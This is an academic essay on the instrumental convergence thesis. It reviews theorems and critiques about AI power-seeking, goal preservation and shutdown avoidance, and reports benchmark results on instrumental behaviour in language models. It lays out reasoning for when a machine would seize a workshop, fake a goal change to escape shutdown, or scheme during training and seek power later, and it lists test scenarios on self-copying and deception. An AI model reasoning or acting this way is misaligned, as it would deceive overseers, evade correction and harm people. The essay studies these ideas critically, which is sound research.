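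Suppose an agent has a goal that it either achieves or doesn't, such as putting one satellite into orbit. With *r* units of resources it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5ʳ, so each unit halves the chance of failure. Success has a utility of 1, and each unit of resources reduces utility by 0.01.

| Units | Chance of success | Gain from the last unit | Expected utility after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
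| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.490 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.845 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.031 | 0.919 |
| 6 | 0.984 | 0.016 | 0.924 |
| 7 | 0.992 | 0.008 | 0.922 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.899 |

The agent stops at six units because the seventh would add 0.008 to its chance of success, less than the 0.01 penalty for acquiring it. Without that penalty, the agent would never stop, because every unit would still add something to its chance of success, though the thirtieth would add less than a billionth. So a limited goal isn't enough to limit the resources an agent acquires.

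Even a tiny cost is enough to stop this agent, though. If each unit cost a millionth instead of a hundredth, the agent would stop at nineteen units, so dividing the cost by ten thousand only roughly triples how much it takes. Whether nineteen units is alarming depends on the unit, since nineteen power stations may be dangerous in a way that nineteen laptops are not. By contrast, suppose an agent has an open-ended goal, such as making paperclips, and every unit makes the same number of them. If the first unit is worth its cost, then so is the millionth, unless costs rise along the way.

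Whether a machine would seek unlimited resources therefore depends on both the benefits and the downsides of acquiring more. It would if acquiring them had no downsides, or if extra resources never lost their value and the downsides never became too great. For a machine whose goals give no weight to people, harming them isn't a downside, so the downsides are mostly time, effort and the risk that somebody stops it.

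In one of Gallow's examples, Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery shop as soon as possible. Gathering resources or developing technology would be irrational, because it would delay the milk. A larger job can change this. Suppose each delivery takes 20 minutes, and Sia could spend an hour getting a faster van that cuts this to 10. Getting the van would make a single delivery 50 minutes later, but it would make no difference to the total time for six deliveries and would save time for seven or more. With at least seven deliveries to make, Sia has a reason to get a van, though not to get every van in town.

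### When one agent's gain is another's loss

An agent can gather resources without taking them from anyone. The danger in the paperclip story is that the machine takes what people need, and the theorems about options don't prove that agents will tend to do this. Turner and colleagues conjectured that when agents care enough about the distant future, optimal policies will tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", extrapolating from results about maps on which the agent is alone.

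Thorstad calls this move premise shifting. The argument for existential risk requires a reason to expect that AI systems would pursue goals whose achievement would disempower humanity. The shutdown theorem supports a different claim, that a system already pursuing such a goal would resist being switched off. This second claim can't replace the first, but it would be important if the first were established, because it answers people who say that we could always pull the plug.

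Thorstad considers two ways to fill the gap. The first is to argue that an agent keeps its options open by taking as many resources as it can, partly so that people can't use them to limit its options. He replies with Gallow's point that a future without people might contain fewer choices, and adds that an agent may value keeping its options open, but not enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is to argue that the agent seeks POWER as Turner and colleagues define it. But an agent that wants to save the whales or benefit humanity would also seek POWER in that sense.

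Thorstad's objection succeeds against the theorem as a complete argument, but avoiding shutdown and disempowering humanity aren't quite as separate as he suggests. If people can no longer switch off a system, they have lost some power, whatever the system wants, though this falls far short of permanent disempowerment. Thorstad says the argument would succeed if agents regarded disempowering all of humanity as necessary to avoid shutdown, so a defender has to show that smaller steps wouldn't be enough.

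The missing premise is about when power is rivalrous, meaning that one agent can have more only if another has less. Suppose two neighbours have separate thermostats. If one buys a better boiler, she can reach temperatures she couldn't reach before, and the other loses nothing. If they share a thermostat and one puts a lock on it, she gains the control that the other loses.

Jacob Stavrianos, who worked with Turner on extending POWER to several agents, noted that it hadn't been clear how to formalise the intuition that most advanced agents would "fight over resources". We can see when to expect this by defining each side's power as the best result it could get, given what the other is doing. Suppose two sides divide ten acres, and each is already doing as well as it can. Their powers then add up to ten, so neither can gain unless the other loses. If they could also drain a marsh to add ten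 more acres, both could gain.

Power becomes more rivalrous as an agent gets closer to having all of it. If one agent could bring about any outcome with certainty, nobody else could be sure of preventing anything it wanted. Below that level, how rivalrous power is depends on what the agents want to control. Vaccines and mathematical proofs can make everyone more powerful at once, but two agents can't both decide what happens to the same acre of land.

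Rivalry is one of several ways a powerful machine could harm us, and Tarsney lists three. The machine's success in gaining power might itself disempower humanity, it might use its power for a final goal that is terrible for us, or its best way to get power might be to kill or enslave us so that we could never threaten it. He doesn't try to establish any of these, because he is defending only the premise that power is a convergent goal.

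### Trade or seizure

Two agents that want the same things needn't fight over them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss two writers who therefore expected advanced machines to be peaceful. Mark Waser argued that cooperation and trade are themselves convergent instrumental goals, and J. Storrs Hall appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

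Suppose a machine can make 100 paperclips or 100 spare parts in an hour, and a workshop run by people can make 1 paperclip or 10 parts. The machine needs 10 parts an hour for repairs. If it makes them itself, it has time left for only 90 paperclips. If it buys them from the workshop for 5 paperclips, it ends the hour with 95. The people get 5 paperclips instead of the 1 they could have made, so both sides are better off.

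This shows that trading is better for the machine than ignoring the workshop, but not that it is better than taking the workshop over. Suppose that with the workshop's land and electricity the machine could make 50 more paperclips an hour, while still making its own parts. Over 1,000 hours, trade gives it 95,000 paperclips and a successful seizure gives it 140,000. If a failed attempt leaves it with nothing, it attacks once its chance of success is above 95/140, about 68%. If the fighting would wreck most of the site, so that it gained only 10 extra paperclips an hour, its chance of success would have to be above 95%.

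Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach the same conclusion in their model, where the agent trades as long as trade brings in more than force would. They think Waser's view is reasonable for a machine that isn't much more powerful than all of humanity, but not for one that could rearrange our part of the world and that we couldn't stop.

Their model doesn't properly represent other agents. It treats them as part of the environment, with reactions the agent can predict. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, point out that a very powerful machine could have some reason for restraint, but only if it expects to meet others as powerful as itself, even elsewhere in the universe. Those others could learn something useful about its goals from how it treats life on Earth. Similarly, a shopkeeper who could safely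 cheat one customer may still not do it in front of the rest.

### Why an agent would keep its goal

Resources are of no use to a paperclip maximiser if its goal changes and it spends them on something else. Bostrom gave the standard argument for goal preservation in 2003. The machine would judge any new goal by its current one, so it would normally reject the change.

Gallow rejects most of Bostrom's list but finds goal preservation the most plausible item on it. Suppose Sia, an AI with randomly chosen desires, will choose tomorrow between making staples and making pins, and cares only about which it makes. Today it can keep its desires or adopt new ones that would lead it to choose staples. There is a 50% chance that Sia prefers pins, in which case it keeps its desires. Otherwise it would make staples either way, so it is indifferent between keeping its desires and changing them.

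Gallow gets a similar result for grand worlds, where Sia may also care about whether its desires change. Suppose Sia gets one particular future if it changes its desires and the better of two others if it keeps them. When the three futures have independent values with the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so Sia keeps its desires two-thirds of the time. With ten products to choose from, it keeps them 10/11 of the time, or about 91%. The formula is the same as for shutdown because here too Sia would give up its choice among several futures by changing its desires.

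Whether preserving a goal helps Sia achieve it depends on the decision Sia faces, as Gallow shows with an example of two buttons. Sia wants to press the left button as many times as possible. But pressing the left button makes it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button makes it want only to press the left one. If Sia acts on each new desire, it presses the left button five times in ten turns. To keep its present desire, it would have to avoid pressing the left button, and so would never get what it wants.

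### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goal. They distinguish means-rationality, choosing suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, choosing ends for good reasons. Defenders of the convergence thesis rely on means-rationality alone. But Southan and colleagues argue that an agent that drops its goal doesn't fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

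Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button that preserves her goal. She paints all through the first day but doesn't press the button, and on the second day she no longer wants to paint and does nothing. It is hard to find a moment at which she has a goal and neglects it, because she works towards the goal for as long as she has it.

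Critics reply that the moment came when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew she wouldn't get one without pressing. Southan and colleagues answer that dropping a goal never makes an agent fail at a goal it still has, because the goal is gone by the time the failure comes. The critics think this confuses failing to achieve a goal with failing to take the means to it. If the last tickets for Friday's train go on sale on Monday, someone who wants to travel but doesn't buy one makes the mistake on Monday.

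The critics seem right about Marian if her goal is for the wall to be blue. But people have more than one kind of goal. A father who loves his daughter would refuse a pill that made him stop caring about her, even though he wouldn't miss the feeling afterwards, because he wants her to be well whether or not he still cares. Someone who wants to finish today's crossword may not mind a pill that replaced their interest in crosswords with an interest in chess, because the crossword matters to them only as long as the interest lasts. Both people seem perfectly rational.

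Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter had drawn a related distinction mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They distinguished agents by which goal they use to evaluate the future and by whether they foresee how a new goal would change their behaviour. Suppose a machine has ten days left and makes 100 paperclips a day for as long as it wants paperclips. It can rewrite its goal so that any state of the world scores 1,000 points a day, but it would then do nothing.

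| How the agent evaluates the future | Keeps its goal | Rewrites its goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the goal it will have at the time | 1,000 | 10,000 | Rewrites |
| By its present goal, without foreseeing that it will behave differently | 1,000 | 1,000 | Doesn't mind |
| By its present goal, foreseeing that it will behave differently | 1,000 | 0 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only for agents of the kind in the bottom row. Miller and colleagues discuss a machine much like the one in the top row, which tampers with its internal record of its success. They say we were wrong about its goal, which was always a high score, and that making paperclips was only one way to get it.

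An expected-utility maximiser with a fixed utility function over how the world turns out belongs in the bottom row if it can foresee the effects of its choices, so the timing problem doesn't refute the standard argument for that kind of agent. But it does show that the argument needs a premise about the agent's goal as well as its skill at choosing means. The timing problem also gives us no reason to expect AI systems to drop their goals. Keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and Goal Pursuit is a claim about what agents will probably do, which may include many things that rationality permits but doesn't require.

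Whether an agent has reason to preserve its goal also depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose two actions would each produce ten paperclips now, but one would also replace the agent's goal with baking cakes. An agent that counts only the next step has no reason to avoid the action that changes its goal. If it looks one step further, it expects twenty paperclips if it keeps its goal and only ten if it loses it.

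### A paperclip maximiser that changes its goal to survive

Even an agent that judges everything by its present goal can have a reason to give that goal up. Miller and colleagues first imagine a paperclip maximiser with roughly human-level intelligence. Its programmers are afraid of it, but they would rather be famous than switch it off, so they ask what it can do to reassure them. It considers promising to look after them, but realises that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and that they would probably see this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' desires, because it expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switch it off.

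Changing its goal can get the machine more paperclips because the programmers respond to the goal itself, as far as they can see it, and not only to behaviour. If they responded only to behaviour, the machine could presumably act friendlier without changing its goal. Miller and colleagues give three conditions that will usually hold when an agent has a reason to change its utility function: it expects the change to serve its old utility function better, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function.

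Suppose that if the machine keeps its goal, the programmers will switch it off with probability 90%, and that it will make a million paperclips if it survives. Its expected total is 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000. If it really changes its goal, it will make half as many paperclips if it survives, but the probability that the programmers switch it off falls to 5%. Its expected total is then 0.95 × 500,000 = 475,000, so it changes its goal.

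It could also pretend to change. It would then make the full million if the programmers never found out and none if they caught it, so pretending beats really changing whenever the chance of being caught is below 52.5%. In the story, the machine decides that the programmers are too likely to catch it. A system has more reason to change its goals honestly when the programmers are better able to check them, and it would do better to lie if nobody could inspect them.

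Other agents can give a machine further reasons to change its goals. Miller and colleagues suggest that it could protect itself from blackmail by making itself hate giving in, provided potential blackmailers know about the change. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser expects to meet enemies, so it makes itself hate green paperclips. Enemies who want to hurt it then make green paperclips, which serves its original goal of having more paperclips.

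An agent can agree to a series of goal changes that together defeat its original goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to both products. Each expects this to produce more of what it originally wanted. They then meet a powerful third machine that wants more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree, because under their shared goal the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximiser has agreed to both changes and now works to reduce the number of paperclips.

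The machine could have prevented this by including in the first change a rule against accepting any later change that is worse by the original standard. Miller and colleagues note that such precautions have a drawback, because allies will trust a machine less if, under its past goals, it left itself an easy way to change again.

All this applies to machines that others could harm. If one machine quickly became far more powerful than everyone else, Miller and colleagues expect that it would probably keep its utility function, since it wouldn't matter how others treated it. If many equally matched machines were barely surviving, each might give up almost everything it originally cared about to become a better ally or a less attractive target. In their story, the paperclip maximiser eventually becomes strong enough to turn every person into paperclips but doesn't, because it really did change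 its goal while it was still weak.

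## From ideal agents to trained systems

Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting a large neural network a little at a time until it behaves as they want on the examples they give it. Any goals it has come out of that process, not from engineers writing them in. The theorems mostly describe agents that never make a mistake and whose goals we treat as random. Turner and colleagues expected later work to extend their theory from optimal policies to learned ones. One attempt drops the assumption that the agent is optimal, and another considers only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training.

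### Agents that anyone can redirect

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced the optimal agent with any decision rule that someone can redirect by changing a parameter. The parameter might be the agent's utility function, the reward function used in training, or a number.

In their simplified version of Pac-Man, the player can die at once by running into a ghost, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the player picks the highest. Death has the highest utility in two of the six possible orders. In each of these, swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's makes the player survive. These swaps produce the other four orders, so the player dies in two orders and survives in four.

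They call a rule retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B by *n* rearrangements if three conditions hold for every parameter setting that favours A.

- Each of the *n* rearrangements turns it into a setting that favours B.
- The parameter is allowed to take all these new settings.
- Different rearrangements never produce the same new setting, even from different starting points.

The settings that favour B then outnumber those that favour A by at least *n* to 1. Leaving ties aside, at least *n*/(*n*+1) of the settings favour B, or two-thirds in the Pac-Man example.

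The player needn't be clever for this to work. The following table applies five rules to the same six orders.

| How the player chooses | Orders that favour death | Orders that favour survival | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Lowest utility | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| At random among endings worth at least 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| At random among all endings | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Always the ghost | 6 | 0 | 0 |

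Only the last rule fails the conditions. A player that always picks the worst ending survives as often as one that always picks the best, because the tendency to survive comes entirely from there being two ways to survive and one way to die. This makes the theorem very general, but it also means the theorem alone gives us no special reason to worry about intelligent agents.

When some outcomes are hard to reach, a training algorithm's ability limits how far a change in rewards can redirect the agent. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. A learning algorithm called DQN never got out of the first room, so no choice of rewards for the items in the temple could have redirected it to the other rooms. Suppose a better algorithm can also explore three more rooms, which contain a sword, while the first room contains only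 a key. If it trains an agent that stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping their rewards would produce an agent that leaves. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods become more useful partly by becoming easier to redirect, since people want methods that work for many different jobs. If they are right, better methods would produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward function.

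But the theorem's implications depend on whether the parameter redirects an agent's actions or its final outcomes. At the start of the game, the player has five possible actions, one of which is going down a ladder. If the rewards are for the action itself, the parameter settings that favour one of the other four outnumber those that favour going down by at least four to one. If the player will die unless it goes down, most agents that care about their next action will die, while most that care about where they end up will survive. Turner and Tadepalli say that redirecting an agent's actions seems less worrying than redirecting its final outcomes, and also less useful. So before we apply the theorem to a trained system, we need to know whether training has made the system care about outcomes.

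The theorem also counts reward functions that designers could choose, regardless of how likely they are to choose them. Thorstad calls this designer neutrality. He argues that such a result shows at most that designers should use some judgement. Choosing well may be hard, but that needs a separate argument.

### Turner's second thoughts

In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli admit to using "reward function" loosely, as if it described the trained agent's goal. Reward changes the network during training, but the network may not pursue reward in new situations. Similarly, someone who wins applause for playing the piano may come to love applause, music, or just the habit of practising.

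Turner has since become a harsh critic of his own theorems. He says he misdirected thousands of hours on them because he had accepted the idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximise reward. He now considers the counting arguments in two of his papers irrelevant. He still thinks the theorems may reveal something interesting about goals that a system represents internally and uses to make plans, but to apply them that way we'd need to know that the system has such goals. He still worries about people who deliberately turn AI systems into agents and give them large projects.

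### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that training gives the agent a goal. They model this goal as a reward function, which may differ from the one the agent's designers used. They call a goal training-compatible if the trained agent acts optimally for it in every state it visited during training.

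Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so running to the end was the best strategy both for an agent with the goal of getting the coin and for one with the goal of reaching the end. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where one action shuts it down and the others don't. The agent can now reach only states it never met in training, so swapping those states' rewards doesn't affect which goals are training-compatible. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 8, which in this model the agent collects only once, and another state, where the agent could stay forever, has a reward of 0.5 per step. With a discount rate of 0.9, staying there forever is worth 10 times the reward per step,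 or 5, so the agent chooses shutdown. If we swap the two rewards, staying is worth 80 and shutdown 0.5, so the agent avoids shutdown.

Every lasting state of this kind gives a different swap. If there are *n* of them, at least n/(n+1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. A state counts towards *n* only if the agent's discounted visits to it add up to more than 1, so the result depends on how patient the agent is. Suppose the agent is at one end of a very long corridor and can stop for good after any number of steps.

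| Discount rate | Stopping places that count | Minimum share of goals that avoid shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 22 | 95.7% |
| 0.99 | 459 | 99.8% |

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and say they would like others to relax them. One is that no reward is negative. This assumption matters for the same reason it did in the example of the coffee robot that lost a point every second. If every state, including shutdown, has a reward of −1, then an agent with a discount rate of 0.9 loses one point by shutting down and ten by carrying on. Because the rewards are all equal, swapping them between states changes nothing, and the agent still shuts down.

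Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. Training then puts no constraint on the rewards in the new situation, and the theorem is close to the original one applied to states outside training. New situations usually have more in common with training than this. A coffee robot that moves to another office will find a kitchen, desks and thirsty people there, and a goal it learned in the old office would presumably still apply. Swapping rewards freely also allows a robot that delivers coffee in the old office but wants only to sit in a stairwell after the move. That goal is training-compatible, but hardly anyone would expect training to produce it. The theorem treats it as no less likely than the others because Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal at random from all those that fit.

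### Can we count goals?

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the general pattern. If we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we are much more likely to get an X.

Carlsmith discussed an argument of this kind in a report on scheming, in which a system pretends to share our aims during training so that it can gain power later. Instrumental convergence makes the number of possible schemers large. Power would help with almost any goal that extends beyond training, and a system that behaves well now is more likely to get the chance to seek it later. A system that behaves well without scheming needs a more specific goal that matches what its trainers reward. There are therefore more ways to get a schemer, so other things being equal we should expect to get one. Carlsmith himself prefers a vaguer version, in which the many goals that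 lead to scheming are a reason to take the possibility seriously unless somebody can explain why training would avoid it.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn to add. There are 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits, and 19,999 possible sums. In an experiment they cite, researchers trained a network on 992 of these addition problems. A function that gets all 992 right could give any answer to the rest. One picked at random from these functions would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting a given new problem right, but trained networks do generalise to new problems.

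Belrose and Pope cite an experiment showing that networks can represent functions that go wrong. The computer scientist Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately looked for networks that fit the training examples but did badly on new ones. They found many, with scores below 53% on a test where guessing gets 50%. Ordinary training found a network that scored 98.5%, although bad ones were close by.

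Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. The probability it gives depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we list goals, scheming looks almost certain, but if we list only "it schemes" and "it doesn't", the chance is 50%. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less.

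Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network keeps its goal separate from the machinery for achieving it, in a slot where training could have put a different goal. Suppose a hospital's computer generates thousands of plans for an operation, and a classifier trained on old cases picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. We might describe the system's goal as avoiding lawsuits, but if it considers more and more plans, they expect it to choose something like cleaning the operating theatre for ever and never operating. They don't expect it to blackmail the managers into cancelling surgery, because that plan looks nothing like the safe plans in the old records. This argument is convincing for a system that judges plans by how they look, but less so for one that predicts their consequences. Carlsmith replied that people do have goals in a fuller sense. Someone who wants to be in New York buys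 a plane ticket because they can see that it will get them there.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected that we should count settings of the network rather than functions. Suppose a tiny network has 20 adjustable bits. A simple rule that uses 5 of them leaves 15 free, so 2¹⁵ or 32,768 settings produce it. A memorised list of answers that uses 18 bits leaves 2 free, so only 4 settings produce it. Even with 100 such lists, the simple rule accounts for about 99% of these settings. By this count, networks should learn to add. But the same count could favour schemers if the goals that lead to scheming are simple.

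Another researcher, Steven Byrnes, argued that they are, because it takes less information to specify a mind that pursues whatever goal happens to be in its memory than one whose goal is to be helpful, and a mind clever enough to scheme would do well in training with either goal. He accepted that deception takes more computation than honesty, because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its story, but he thought this might matter very little. He also agreed that counting provides negligible evidence about systems that can't scheme. Turner's answer to this line of reply is that nobody understands large networks well enough to do the count, and Hubinger accepts that we can't yet do it effectively.

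Carlsmith thinks a rough count is still reasonable while we know this little. Suppose Bob ate out on Saturday in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Chinese food is a sensible guess, with a probability of about 91% if every restaurant is equally likely. If we learned that he played golf last week, in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses, we'd know that he doesn't choose his leisure activities at random, but we'd learn little about what he eats. But if we learned that he hates Chinese food, we'd stop relying on the count.

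Carlsmith is right that we should rely on a count only when we have no better evidence. But we have some evidence about how training selects among patterns, and it makes the robot in the stairwell very unlikely. CoinRun is a good test because running to the end is about as simple a pattern as getting the coin. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that when researchers moved the coin in just a couple of percent of training levels, the agent learned to go for the coin. Vast numbers of strange rules would have fitted those few levels equally well. So training doesn't select at random from everything that fits, but it can still produce a simple goal we didn't intend. We have to look at the goal itself to find out whether it would lead to power-seeking.

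### Values an agent could easily have had

Thorstad's complaint about reordered values is a similar objection to the original shutdown theorem. His example agent assigns the eight states on the two-room map the values (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1), where the 3 is for shutdown. These values can be arranged in 1,680 ways. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, shutdown is better than every alternative in just 321 of them, or 19%.

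This doesn't show that the agent was lucky to want shutdown. Thorstad compares the agent's case to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. With those values swapped, he would rob her. If he could also blackmail her (−150) or murder her (−500), 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four options would favour a crime, compared with one of two before. But having more crimes to choose from doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Someone with different genes and a different upbringing might have had the swapped values, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have had them.

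Whether an agent could easily have had other values depends partly on what its training allowed it to tell apart. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always at the end, so a small accident could have led the agent to value either the coin or the end of the level. Helping people and robbing them, however, are very different in almost anyone's upbringing and in almost everything a language model reads. Designers can also train a system on thousands of requests to shut down. They can't easily include a real opportunity to take control of a country's power grid, so they have to rely on what the system learned from smaller opportunities. Krakovna and Kramar's assumption of a completely new situation is most plausible here, although even this situation would closely resemble stories and history that a language model has read.

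### How training could produce a bad goal

Designers can reward the wrong thing, an error researchers call reward misspecification. In one case Thorstad describes, an agent was supposed to water tomatoes but was rewarded for seeing fewer dry ones. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

Even if the reward is right, the agent can learn a goal that matches it only in training. This is goal misgeneralisation, as in CoinRun. In another example, from Thorstad, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent learned two goals, collecting keys and opening chests, and in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests.

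The keys are especially relevant to instrumental convergence because a key is useful only for opening a chest, but the agent ended up collecting keys for their own sake. If money, information and access help with many of the tasks we train a system on, it might come to value them for their own sake too. It would then seek them even when they didn't help with anything else, so the usual argument that a modest task needs only modest resources wouldn't apply. Collecting keys in a video game is very weak evidence that this will happen on a large scale, but it shows how the problem could start.

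Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe how training could strengthen a bad goal that a system already has. Suppose a system wants something its designers would object to, and understands that they will penalise it if they notice. While it expects them to be watching, its best plan is to do what they want. This earns it high reward, which reinforces the goal that led to the good behaviour. Once the system can tell that training is over, it may seek power more openly. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann speculate that such systems could gain enough power to seriously threaten humanity.

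This argument depends on a system having the bad goal before training reinforces it, but it doesn't require a count of all possible goals. Suppose two systems both earn full marks, one with the goal of helping and the other with the goal of avoiding correction. Training reinforces both, and the designers can't tell from the marks alone which one they have. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue separately that very capable systems will probably develop misaligned goals that extend far beyond the task at hand, and their account of reinforcement depends on this claim.

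### Knowing what people mean

Most of these accidents involved simple agents that had no information about what their designers wanted. As Thorstad reports their case, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that language models are much less likely than such agents to exploit a badly worded instruction, because they have a good grasp of morality. People can give these models goals in ordinary language instead of reducing them to a formula.

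Thorstad asked GPT-4o about curing cancer, and also whether it would play a game by collecting keys and leaving the chests closed. It answered that this would be a poor strategy because the game rewards opened chests. He expects goals to misgeneralise less as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations. He thinks no known case comes close to the kind of error that would lead a system to disempower humanity.

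He also sees a tension in many arguments for catastrophe, and calls it the wise fool problem. The agent in these arguments is clever enough to defeat humanity, but the methods used to model it are too simple to represent the reasons against doing so. This is a fair complaint about agents like the one with the bucket, since a system that could outwit governments would surely know that people who ask for a cure for cancer don't want to be given tumours.

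But a system can know what people want without wanting it too. A fraudster, for example, needs to understand victims well to deceive them. In Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's story, the system uses its understanding to avoid being caught. Thorstad himself separates moral understanding from moral motivation. He says that anyone who expects superintelligent systems to lack the motivation must argue for it, and that pointing to ordinary imperfection isn't enough, since he isn't perfectly motivated either.

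A language agent's goals are harder to separate from its understanding than a fraudster's are. When a shopkeeper asks such a system to raise sales, the model has to interpret the request before it can plan anything, and its interpretation normally includes not cheating the customers. Its understanding therefore helps to determine what it tries to do, which is a real advantage over an agent that pursues a number. But a developer may then train the same model further by rewarding it for higher sales, and if cheating raises sales without anybody noticing, the training rewards cheating. The model could still explain why cheating is wrong, so observing what it does on a task where cheating would help it succeed is a better test than asking it.

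## Testing for instrumental behaviour in existing systems

Researchers have recently run many tests in which a language model had something to gain from cheating, resisting shutdown or hiding what it was doing, to see whether it would. Some of the results are alarming, but the instrumental convergence thesis is about means that many goals share, so alarming behaviour isn't automatically evidence for it. A chatbot that insults customers is misbehaving, for example, but insults don't help with most goals. A test supports the thesis only to the extent that the behaviour has four features.

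1. It appears under different goals. If a model resists shutdown while solving maths problems, we know only that one goal can lead to resistance.
2. Nobody asked for it. A model that breaks rules after someone tells it to succeed at any cost may simply be obeying.
3. It serves the goal. An agent that collects money it has no use for isn't choosing means to an end.
4. It isn't just imitation of text about AI. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, which includes decades of stories about computers that refuse to be switched off.

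Researchers can check the last two marks together by changing whether the behaviour would help the model achieve its goal and keeping everything else the same. Suppose a model resists shutdown in 60% of runs when shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task. If it also resists in 58% of runs when the task is already finished, it is probably acting out a role. If it resists in only 2% of those runs, it is responding to the effect shutdown would have on its task.

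Blackmail by an AI system harms the victim even if the system is imitating fiction. But the cause matters for prevention, because imitation depends on a model's training data, which developers can change. If the instrumental convergence thesis is right, blackmail should become more common as systems get better at pursuing goals, whatever data they were trained on.

### Asking a model for its plan

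In their 2025 paper *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, Yufei He and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written scenarios in six groups: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. The model being tested describes what it would do, and a second language model scores the answer from 0 to 1 for signs of the behaviour. The instrumental rate is the share of answers that score at least 0.5.

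Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the benchmark to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. They chose it because its developers have released copies from many stages. The model learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by practising tasks such as maths and coding, where a program can check the results and reward correct ones. Alparslan and colleagues gave the same 76 scenarios to 16 copies, including copies from these stages.

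| Stage of training | Answers that count | Instrumental rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 19 | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| Better and worse answers | 29 | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Checked tasks, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Checked tasks, step 600 | 24 | 31.6% | 22–43% |
| Checked tasks, step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% | 9–25% |
| Final release | 9 | 11.8% | 5–20% |

The rate rose before the practice on checked tasks began, peaked early in that practice, and ended below its starting point. Between the first copy in the table and the last, the model stopped giving instrumental answers in 13 scenarios and started giving them in 3. If the two copies were equally prone to such answers, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 2% of the time. The peak is less certain because it is the highest of 16 noisy measurements. The rate also fell overall in a larger model from the same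 family, with 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, where it began at 35.5% and ended at 22.4%.

The instrumental rate fell by more than half, but the average score fell by only about a quarter, from 0.303 to 0.224. A second judge agreed with the first on 69% of answers on average, but on only 55% at the peak, where coin tosses would have produced 50% agreement. Alparslan and colleagues therefore trust the direction of the change more than the percentages. They also checked whether the model was only reacting to the sinister tone of 41 of the scenarios, and found that removing a simple effect of tone left the fall unchanged.

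Another possible limitation, which the paper doesn't list, is that it cut every answer off at 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 750 words. A model trained to reason at length might not have reached its plan by then, and practice on hard problems tends to make such models reason for longer.

The benchmark does well on the first mark, since its scenarios range from running a climate conference to widening access to education. It does badly on the second. The conference prompt asks the model to include steps "that humans may not immediately notice", so a model that suggests such steps is doing what it was asked. In another scenario, a team member falls ill, and the prompt warns the model that its boss cares only about results and may replace it. The benchmark also has trouble with the fourth mark, because a model asked to describe what an AI would do in a difficult situation might imitate existing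 text of that kind.

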